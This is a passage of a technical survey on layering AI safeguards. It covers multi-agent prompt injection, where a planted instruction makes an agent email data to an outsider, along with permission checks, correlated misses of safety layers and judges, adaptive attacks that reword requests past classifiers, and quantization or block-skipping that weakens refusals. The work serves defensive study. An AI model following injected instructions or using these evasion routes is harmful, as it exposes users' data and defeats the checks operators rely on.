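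The most serious gap appears when one protected agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The orchestrator's program inserted a summary of database text into its message to the notification agent, and the summary contained a planted instruction. The notification agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planner followed the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

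The whole system lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it individually. An agent's guarantee depends on its user's request being trusted, but here the user was another agent, which did not guarantee that its requests could be trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass on what they read, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has some request that breaks control-flow integrity.

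Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents in two. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output, and the interpreter enforces this. Everything else travels as labeled values that the receiving planner cannot see. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and no data policies:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
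|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. On the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL's average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than individual CaMeL's. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but it may still need CaMeL because these attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested. The repair covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single parent, and it has the same gaps in label tracking as CaMeL.

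### What permission checks cannot judge

These checks can guarantee who may do what with which data, but they cannot detect whether permitted text is harmful. If a planted instruction makes the reader write a false or abusive summary, the interpreter will still deliver it to Dana, because she is allowed to read text from that source.

Garby and colleagues ran into this limit with Randori, an agent written in their own language. To complete more tasks, its planner may *endorse* a flow in advance by declaring that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used in a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without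 endorsement the attack fails, but so does the task when the file is genuine, because a data-flow check can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

If the policy itself is wrong, the software still enforces it. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A permission check on every call would have approved the deletion, because the agent's account allowed it.

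Labels can also be wrong. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL for trusting the initial request, which may include text the user pasted from elsewhere. Content from suppliers may also be untrustworthy. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop. An operator that had labeled everything from its cloud provider as trusted would have let these prompts reach the planner.

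Operators can find some of these mistakes without involving a model. They can list the calls that must fail, such as deleting a log or emailing a customer record to an outside address, and try each one with the agent's credentials. David C also suggests monitoring failed tool calls in production, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack.

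## Assigning each property to a layer and estimating the combined protection

A permission check can stop a refund above the limit, but it can't tell whether a reply invents a refund policy. A classifier might catch the invented policy, but it would sometimes miss an excessive refund. An operator therefore has to choose the enforcing layer separately for each property, in five steps:

1. State the property precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a session violated it. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague. "No order receives more than 50 euros in refunds without a manager's approval" is precise, and it makes clear that three refunds of 20 euros on one order need approval.
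2. Ask whether ordinary software can check the property exactly. If it can check only part, split the property and treat the parts separately.
3. Find the last layer that receives everything the check needs. A check there also covers faults in the earlier layers.
4. Ask who can change or bypass that layer. If the people whom the property should restrain can do so, close the bypass or choose another layer.
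5. Add other layers as support, and record what each contributes. A supporting layer can reduce the number of violations that reach the main check, or catch some that the main check misses.

Steps 3 and 4 can point to different layers. The application is the last layer to receive a reply, but someone who downloads open weights controls the application, the classifiers and the sampler. The developer of those weights can therefore enforce a property only through training, even if training is poorly suited to it.

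### Five properties of a customer-service agent

Suppose the shop's assistant can look up orders, send email and issue refunds. Because the application receives the finished text, it should parse every reply and reject any that does not fit the JSON schema. The grammar engine makes rejections rare, but it cannot guarantee valid JSON because a reply that reaches its length limit can still break off in the middle of a record.

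For refunds, the payment service acts last, and only it has a record of refunds that staff have already issued by phone. It needs the order number, the total refunded so far, and a manager's approval for the amount of this refund. The agent's account must not be able to create approvals or change the limit.

Keeping customer data from outsiders requires knowing both where the data came from and where it is going. An email server has the destination address, but it can't detect that a sentence paraphrases a customer's record. The layer that runs the agent's tools can check both if it labels data as the data moves, as CaMeL does. Natanzi and Tang point out that privacy defenses protect only particular locations. Preventing a model from memorizing its training data does not stop a search tool from returning too many records, and access rules for the search tool do not protect secrets in the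 system prompt.

No program can decide exactly whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. The exchange classifier is the best available choice because it judges the complete reply together with the prompt. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, the shop can also add a classifier with a very strict threshold without wrongly blocking many customers, because they rarely have a legitimate reason to ask about explosives.

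Models usually invent policies without any attacker involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats fabrication as a normal failure of these systems, and recommends tying replies to sources, checking citations and reviewing replies before anyone relies on them. The shop can enforce part of this property exactly by having the model choose a policy passage by number and the application insert the approved wording. A second model has to judge whether the passage answers the customer's question and whether the first model's own sentences agree with it, because ordinary code can't confirm either.

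| Property | Chosen layer | Support | Main assumption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply the application uses is valid JSON | Parser in the application | Grammar engine; refusal option in the schema | The application acts only on the parsed values | Valid records with false or harmful content |
| No order gets more than 50 euros in refunds without approval | Payment service | System prompt rule; approval screen showing the amount and reason | Every refund goes through the service, and the agent cannot create approvals | Undeserved refunds below the limit; managers who approve out of habit |
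| No customer data goes to outsiders | Tool layer that labels data and checks recipients | Database access limited to one customer; network limits; no outside links or images in replies | The labels are correct, and no outgoing channel avoids the check | An impostor who logs in as the customer |
| No help with weapons | Exchange classifier run by the host | Trained refusals; strict topic limits; monitoring of accounts | Real attacks resemble the tested ones | Disguised requests, or requests split across conversations |
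| No invented company policy | Application that inserts approved wording, with a second model checking the rest | Search over current policies; staff review of unusual promises | The policy collection is current and complete | Correct wording applied to the wrong case; errors that both models make |

The checks on JSON, refunds and recipients are exact as long as their assumptions hold. The operator needs measured error rates for the checks on weapons and invented policy.

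### Whether safety belongs in the model

In this table, trained refusals are only a supporting layer, and Ball and colleagues would object to that, at least for weapons. They conclude from their theorems on filtering that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They add that an operator with a trustworthy filter as capable as the untrusted model could use the filter instead. Their target is a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Ball and colleagues also argue that the only way to learn how harmful some actions are is to carry them out.

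That argument is weaker when a host distrusts its model only because users manipulate it. A second copy of the model that only judges finished replies has a different task and different input, so an attacker has to mislead both copies. The argument also doesn't apply to the refund limit, because the payment service compares two numbers and looks up an approval, which doesn't require understanding why the model requested the refund.

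Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue nearly the opposite, that safety depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary email about a deadline, with the malicious part on the web page it links to. The model has no access to that page, so it could prevent phishing only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead place defenses, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, where attackers use the output. They also expect misuse to be easier to identify afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than by judging each query as it arrives.

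They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, which they say models should refuse to produce. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for other failures such as prompt injection.

Biological weapons are a harder case for their view. They argue that a model could reliably avoid helping a bioterrorist only by refusing all bioengineering questions, because most of what a bioterrorist would ask is general. But Anthropic's loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards suggests that workable settings exist between answering everything and refusing everything. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

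Specifying the property resolves much of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues' view fits properties that take about as much skill to judge as the reply took to write, such as whether a complicated business plan quietly harms some customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits cases where the same text is harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and what they may do with it, as with refunds and customer data. Layered defense suits properties that no single layer can judge reliably, including weapons and invented policy, but it helps less if the layers fail on the same requests.

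### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is that three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss only 0.1%. The calculation that always holds is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \cdot m_{2|1} \cdot m_{3|1,2}$$

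Here $m_1$ is the share of harmful requests that layer 1 misses. The *conditional miss rate* $m_{2|1}$ is the share that layer 2 misses among those that layer 1 has already missed, and $m_{3|1,2}$ is the share that layer 3 misses among those that both have missed. For 10,000 harmful requests and three layers that each miss 10% when tested alone:

| Conditional miss rate of layers 2 and 3 | Left after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
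|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 (0.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 640 (6.4%) |
| 100% (same misses) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (10%) |

Testing each layer separately would give the same 10% in every row, although the middle stack lets through 64 times as many requests as the top one.

Layers can fail together without sharing any component, simply because some requests are harder than others. Let $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$ be the chances that two layers miss request x. Even if the layers err independently on each particular request, over all requests

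$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The covariance is positive when requests that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised, and each layer misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall, but 6.8% of harmful requests get past both layers instead of 1%. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty alone can make independently written programs fail together. The covariance can also be negative, if one layer does best on the requests that are hardest for the other.

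Training methods can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. They calculated that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if perfectly correlated.

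Three methods take few resources to apply today: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same technique with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five of the seven weaknesses they consider, including models that only pretend to be aligned. Two other methods, training models by having them debate each other before a judge and adjusting a model's internal representations, overlap much less. The only weakness these two clearly share is that training may generalize in dangerous ways.

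Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failures. Still, an operator should not count several training methods as separate layers, because they all act on the same weights and a single fine-tuning run can weaken all of them.

### What one layer adds to another

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions by agents. Of 1,119 labeled actions, 560 should have been blocked. One layer matched the text of each action against 174 rules, and the others used language models as judges.

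| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Each judge missed 10.5% of all the dangerous actions but 49% of those that the other judge had missed. The rules missed only 12% of those that the layer paired with them had missed, close to their usual miss rate. Pairing judges from different companies was hardly better than pairing judges from the same company.

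Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges are worth 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge are worth 2.1. The three layers with an 80% conditional miss rate are worth 1.2. A high n does not mean that the layers are good, because the formula measures only how their misses combine.

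The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and software infrastructure, an area they were not written for. On the main data, Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but a formal test did not establish independence. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and the judges failed together much more often.

A layer's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how much protection it added. An extra package of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions missed by any group of three judges. (The table gives 13.4% instead of 13.9% because it counts requests for human review as catches rather than misses.) Each group of three missed 19 to 32 actions, depending on which judges were in it. The original rules caught 17 to 28 of these, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.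 An operator with three judges would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another judge.

How requests for human review are counted can change such conclusions. One of Yang's judges asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers stopped all 47 and 9.8% if they stopped none. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on this choice. An operator should count a request for review as a catch only if someone will actually handle it in time, and should then test how often reviewers reject dangerous actions.

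### Measuring conditional miss rates

To measure conditional miss rates, a tester runs every layer on the same harmful cases and records every verdict. A production stack usually stops at the first block, so its logs lack the later layers' verdicts. The test version should record each block and continue. From these verdicts, the tester can calculate the miss rate for any combination or order of layers that only approve or block. Layers that change the prompt or the reply need a separate run for each arrangement, because later layers then receive different text.

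Few harmful cases reach the later layers, so a small test can make the combined protection look better than it is. If each layer misses 10% of what reaches it, only 100 of 10,000 harmful cases reach the third layer. On one of Yang's three sets, the rules, a judge or both caught each of the 129 dangerous actions, but a true joint miss rate of up to 2.8% is consistent with that result. The tester should calculate the margin of error from the count of joint misses, not multiply the individual rates and treat the product as a measurement.

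The test also needs a run without any safeguards, because a layer may block mostly requests that would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two older open models. On Llama-2-7B, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts and still hardly changed which prompts succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked ones by itself. The useful figure is the reduction in harmful replies that a layer achieves when added to the others. For a second layer that only approves or blocks, this is

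$$m_1\,(1 - m_{2|1})$$

with both rates calculated over requests that would otherwise produce harm. A second judge with a conditional miss rate of 49% still halves the number of harmful actions that get through, which may justify its cost even though it achieves far less than multiplication would suggest.

### How false alarms add up

If any layer can block a request by itself, every layer can also block harmless ones. When layer i wrongly flags a share $f_i$ of harmless requests and the errors are independent, the stack wrongly blocks

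$$F = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

If three layers each have a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9% of harmless requests. The total is 2% if they all flag the same requests and 6% if their flags never overlap. Compared with fully overlapping errors, independent errors reduce misses but increase false alarms.

The operator can instead require two of the three layers to agree before blocking. If errors are independent, this cuts false alarms from 5.9% to 0.12%. But if each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. For weapons, the shop would probably let any single layer block. For invented policy, it might require agreement or send disputed replies to staff, because blocking a correct answer annoys customers and most mistakes can be corrected.

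These formulas assume that layers don't alter what the others receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how badly this assumption can fail. Without safeguards, their Vicuna-7B model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With each of seven safeguards added separately, the system failed to answer between 8 and 39, and 60 prompts went unanswered in at least one of these seven tests. With all seven safeguards together, it failed to answer 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the system with all seven safeguards answered only 2.

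Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the additional refusals to two safeguards that change how the model generates its reply. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other runs several altered copies of the user's prompt and takes a majority vote. Testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed these refusals.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A conditional miss rate describes the requests in the test, while an attacker looks for requests that every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that a tester could easily confuse:

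- how often the same harmful task gets past two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each
- how often the same prompt gets past both
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack

The formula for conditional misses should use only the rate for the same prompt. The operator of a stack under attack needs the rate for the complete stack, which separate tests of its layers do not measure. In experiments on Vicuna-7B, six safeguards without the strongest one together let through 57% of attacks. Combining the results of separate attacks on each safeguard had predicted 47%, and the best single safeguard let through 65%.

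Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it probably comes from chance in the attacks. Their attack succeeded against the unprotected model on about 74% of tasks, though not on the same tasks each time. The correlation they report between runs implies that two runs would both succeed on about 67% of tasks. Treating those runs as tests of two separate layers would therefore predict a seven-point drop in attack success, even with no safeguards in place. The gaps for the four pairs of safeguards they tested were similar, at 7 to 9 points. Whether the cause is interactions or chance, combining results from separate attacks makes a stack look safer than it is.

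The choice of attack also affects which layer looks best. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard, a separate classifier model, let through 3% of one kind of attack. A second kind made a thirtieth as many attempts per task but succeeded 19% of the time, because it rewrote requests so that the classifier labeled them harmless. The second attack did worse than the first against every other safeguard. Testing with only the first attack would have given the operator too much confidence in the layer that contributed most.

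In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline that reduced an existing attack's success rate to 0% on one benchmark, but an attack adapted to the pipeline's layers succeeded 71% of the time. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a stack will resist someone who studies it. Testers should attack the complete stack, know how its layers work, and have time to adapt after each failed attempt. They should report the time and number of attempts they used along with the success rate, because finding no successful attack in 20 hours is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 2,000.

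For the shop, this kind of testing matters most for the weapons property, where new wording can defeat every layer. The refund limit needs a different test because rewording a request does not change the comparison in the payment service. Testers should look for a way around that comparison, such as an old interface that issues refunds without checking the total, or an account that lets the agent approve its own request. The shop can estimate how often the assistant invents policies from a sample of ordinary conversations, but the sample should include some customers who press the assistant for a promise it should not make.

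## Retesting safety after one layer changes

Every measured rate in a contract describes one configuration, and a change to any layer can make that rate outdated. Quantization is a good example because it is very common and someone other than the developer often does it. People who quantize a model usually check only whether it is as capable as before.

A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in its group. In a group that runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the permitted values are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.15. Each group also stores its spacing and starting point, which adds half a bit per weight. This reduces a model from 16 bits per weight to 4.5, a little over a quarter of its original size.

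### Quality scores that miss a loss of refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, of which 45 are quantized builds and six are reference versions, the most precise available for each model. The models come from four families and have at most about 7 billion parameters.

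In nine builds, the quality score stayed within 2 points of the reference or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A team that tested quality first, and safety only when quality looked doubtful, would probably have approved all nine. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. The quality score measures how closely the meaning of a reply matches a reference text, so it can improve while the model becomes more likely to help with harmful requests.

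The losses were concentrated in two formats, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights to 4 bits. The other formats in the table are GGUF files of different sizes, from about 8 bits per weight down to 2 or 3.

| Format | Builds tested | Quality held, refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
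| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last two columns measure refusal differently and do not fully agree. By the judge model's labels, no GPTQ build changed by as much as 68 points, and the Q3_K_S build would not have reached the 10-point threshold. Several AWQ and GPTQ builds lost far too much for the disagreement to matter.

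The quality scores cannot be adjusted to work as a safety test. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, and in every pair the two rose together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others. Examining the model's activations did not help either, because the direction associated with refusing was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals did flag all the dangerous builds and cleared about half of the 45 builds, but its weights and cut-offs came from those same builds.

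Some quantization methods train the model while compressing it, which makes two changes at once. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied one such method, QLoRA, to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only ten training examples. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 42.3% with harmless examples and to 85.3% with harmful ones. AWQ without such training did less damage. At a high temperature, the original model gave harmful content for 29.8% of requests and the 4-bit version for 42.4%. Comparing the 42.4% with the 0.3% measured under ordinary settings would wrongly attribute the effect of temperature to quantization.

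### Counting flips in both directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a more careful design on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt went to the original model and to the quantized build, with greedy decoding. Let b be the number of prompts to which only the original gave a harmful reply, c the number to which only the new build did, and n the total. Then

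$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

The *shift* is the change in the overall rate of harmful replies. The *churn* is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction.

One kind of test used 562 harmful requests and prefilled the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts without a prefill. The counts below for the 8-bit build are calculated from the published percentages.

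| Build and test | Only original harmful | Only new build harmful | Churn | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit, prefilled | 25 | 29 | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, prefilled | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, prefilled | 33 | 68 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | 54 | 13 | 16.8% | −10.3 |

The 8-bit build is a control because it predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so it should not change how often the model refuses. But 8-bit builds of the three models changed between 3.0% and 10.1% of the labels in the prefilled test. The changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, and none of the three net shifts was significant. So a tester who found a few prompts that the original refused and the new build answered could mistake this instability for damage.

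If a change has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as Llama's 54 to 13 is then less than one in a million. This calculation, McNemar's exact test, uses only the prompts on which the two builds differ.

At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted significantly, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued more harmful replies after a prefill, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Each shift appeared in only one of the two tests, so running only the jailbreaks would have missed the problem with Qwen2.5-3B. The third model, Qwen3-4B, had no significant shift in either test.

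### Why the particular rounding error matters

Refusals may be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would weaken them. Kaya tested this with artificial versions of the rounding error, E = Q(W) − W, where W is a matrix of original weights and Q(W) is the rounded version. Kaya's builds used the weights W + aE, with a equal to −1, ½, 1 or 2. Setting a to −1 reverses every error without changing its size. Six more builds replaced E with errors of the same size in a random pattern, made by shuffling the real errors within each group or drawing new ones.

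| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | +2.7 points | −5.8 |
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

If only the size mattered, the reversed and random errors would have moved each model in the same direction as the real one. Instead, reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and the random errors nearly averaged out. A first-order approximation behaves in this way. For small errors, the change in compliance is roughly

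$$\Delta \approx a \sum_i g_i E_i$$

where $g_i$ is how strongly compliance responds to weight i. The sum depends on whether the errors happen to line up with the sensitive weights, and a random pattern is as likely to push it up as down.

The evidence for Llama is less clear than for Qwen. Neither reversed build on its own differed significantly from the original, and Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. Six random errors per model also give only a rough estimate of a typical disturbance's effect.

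Neither the number of bits nor a general measure of damage identifies a safe build. At half the real error, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as before but already complied 5.8 points less often. Other 4-bit methods, which produce different errors, had different effects. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and the GGUF format Q4_K_M shifted neither model. Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with Q4_K_M, but the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B in that study refused 23 points less often. The two studies used different requests and may have used different AWQ software or sample text, so "AWQ, 4-bit" is too vague for a contract, which should identify the exact file by its checksum.

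All of these models are small, and neither study shows what happens to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the results show that a safety test result for one build can be wrong for another build of the same model. An attacker can also make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization.

### A procedure for retesting

Most of this design also works for changes other than quantization:

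1. Keep everything else the same, including the prompts, the template, the decoding settings and the grader. Small differences are easy to overlook. Llama's template, for example, inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the prompts identical.
2. Before looking at any results, decide how large a shift is acceptable and which prompts will decide the matter.
3. Run a control change that should not affect safety. For a 4-bit build, this can be an 8-bit build. For a new server, it can be a second copy of the old one.
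4. Count the flips in each direction, and report the shift and the churn separately for the new build and the control.
5. Have people read the replies whose labels flipped, along with a random sample of those whose labels did not.
6. Run harmless requests as well, since a build that refuses more of everything can look safer.

The margin in step 2 matters because a small test can miss a large effect, so a result that is not significant does not show that nothing changed. Kaya treated two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay entirely between −5 and +5 points. For 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B in the prefilled test, the interval was −3.0 to +3.0, which met this criterion. For Qwen3-4B, by human labels, the interval was −10.8 to +0.3. That shift was not significant, but the interval extended below −5, so the result did not establish equivalence.

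A 5-point margin suits an experiment in which a fifth of the replies are harmful. It is far too wide for a contract with a limit of 2%, because a rise from 1% to 5% could pass. The number of prompts needed depends on the margin and the churn. If the true shift is near zero, half the width of the 90% interval is about

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{n}}$$

If 10% of prompts change outcome after the layer changes, about 110 prompts are enough to narrow the confidence interval to ±5 points, but ±1 point takes about 2,700. A test with only this many prompts will still often fail to confirm equivalence, because chance moves the center of the interval, so the test should be larger.

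When Kaya sampled replies at temperature 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, two control runs of the same original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. An original run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4% respectively, so most of these disagreements would have happened without any change to the weights. A tester who samples replies should therefore draw several per prompt from each version and compare the rates.

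The measured size of an effect can depend heavily on whether humans or the judge label the replies. Qwen's shift after a prefill was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the human figure. Many replies were cut off at 128 tokens just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as compliance. The random sample in step 5 matters because the judge can also mislabel both replies to a prompt, in which case no flip appears.

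A surprising result should be retested on fresh prompts before anyone acts on it. On a first set of 200 jailbreaks, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new ones, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Similarly, if a team tests many builds and keeps the one with the best score, that build will usually score worse on new prompts.

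Very rare failures need a different calculation, because there may be no flips to count. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials still allows a failure rate of about 1% (1.2% by the Clopper-Pearson bound used earlier), and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Three hundred rewordings of the same request are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. The rule also doesn't account for an attacker who studies the system and picks the requests most likely to work.

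The operator should test the changed layer separately before testing the complete stack. Suppose quantization raises the share of harmful replies from 2% to 6%, and a classifier after the model misses a tenth of them. The share of harmful replies that reach users then rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. In 300 requests to the model alone, the expected number of harmful replies rises from 6 to 18. Testing the complete stack would take 3,000 requests to produce the same counts. The stack still needs its own test, because the classifier may catch a smaller share of the quantized model's harmful replies.

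### Changes that leave the weights alone

A server can also change a model's refusals without altering its weights. A language model passes each token through a series of processing blocks (also called layers), 32 of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To save computation, some systems skip blocks for easy tokens.

Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that skipping blocks can severely weaken refusals. On harmful requests from a jailbreak collection, the full model gave harmful replies 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth and 31.3% for DiffSkip, two versions that skip blocks. These rates match 8, 40 and 30 out of 96 requests, so the margins of error are wide, but the increases are much larger than chance would explain. A general quality test would have given little warning about FlexiDepth, which scored 65.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.0% for the full model.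 Both versions also refused more harmless requests, 12.0% compared with 4.4% for the full model.

To find the cause, Li and Harris restored the skipped blocks at different times in FlexiDepth:

| Skipped blocks restored | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the reply | 36.4% | 4.8% |
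| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the damage thus occurred while the model was reading the request. In a separate test that restored one block at a time during reading, restoring block 18 or 20 reduced harmful replies from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring block 32 made no difference. As with rounding errors, the size of a change poorly predicts its effect.

Li and Harris also trained a system to choose which blocks to skip, using feedback on whether complete replies were safe. It gave harmful replies to 30.2% of the jailbreaks, a lower rate than FlexiDepth's but still over three times the full model's. It used 30% less computation than the full model on mathematics problems, but about a third more on the jailbreaks, because its replies were longer than the full model's short refusals. An operator should therefore measure both savings and safety on realistic traffic.

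*Batching* has a much smaller effect. Servers process several requests at once, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a different total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, because each sum would round back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,010. Differences of this kind, though far smaller, can change which token has the highest score.

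In Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), automatic labels on safety prompts changed in 0.51% of comparisons between batch settings. One person read 63 of the changed cases and found a real change of behavior in 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatic rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more of the changes were toward refusal than toward compliance. The models whose text changed most under batching also had the most safety changes, so an operator can screen for the problem by comparing ordinary replies across batch settings.

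Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the variation caused by changes in that order. Of 55 cases that had flipped, 22 flipped again under the standard version of vLLM and none under a version with fixed ordering. The tests used small models on one kind of hardware. Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, because its effects are much larger, and then testing refusals at the batch settings in use.

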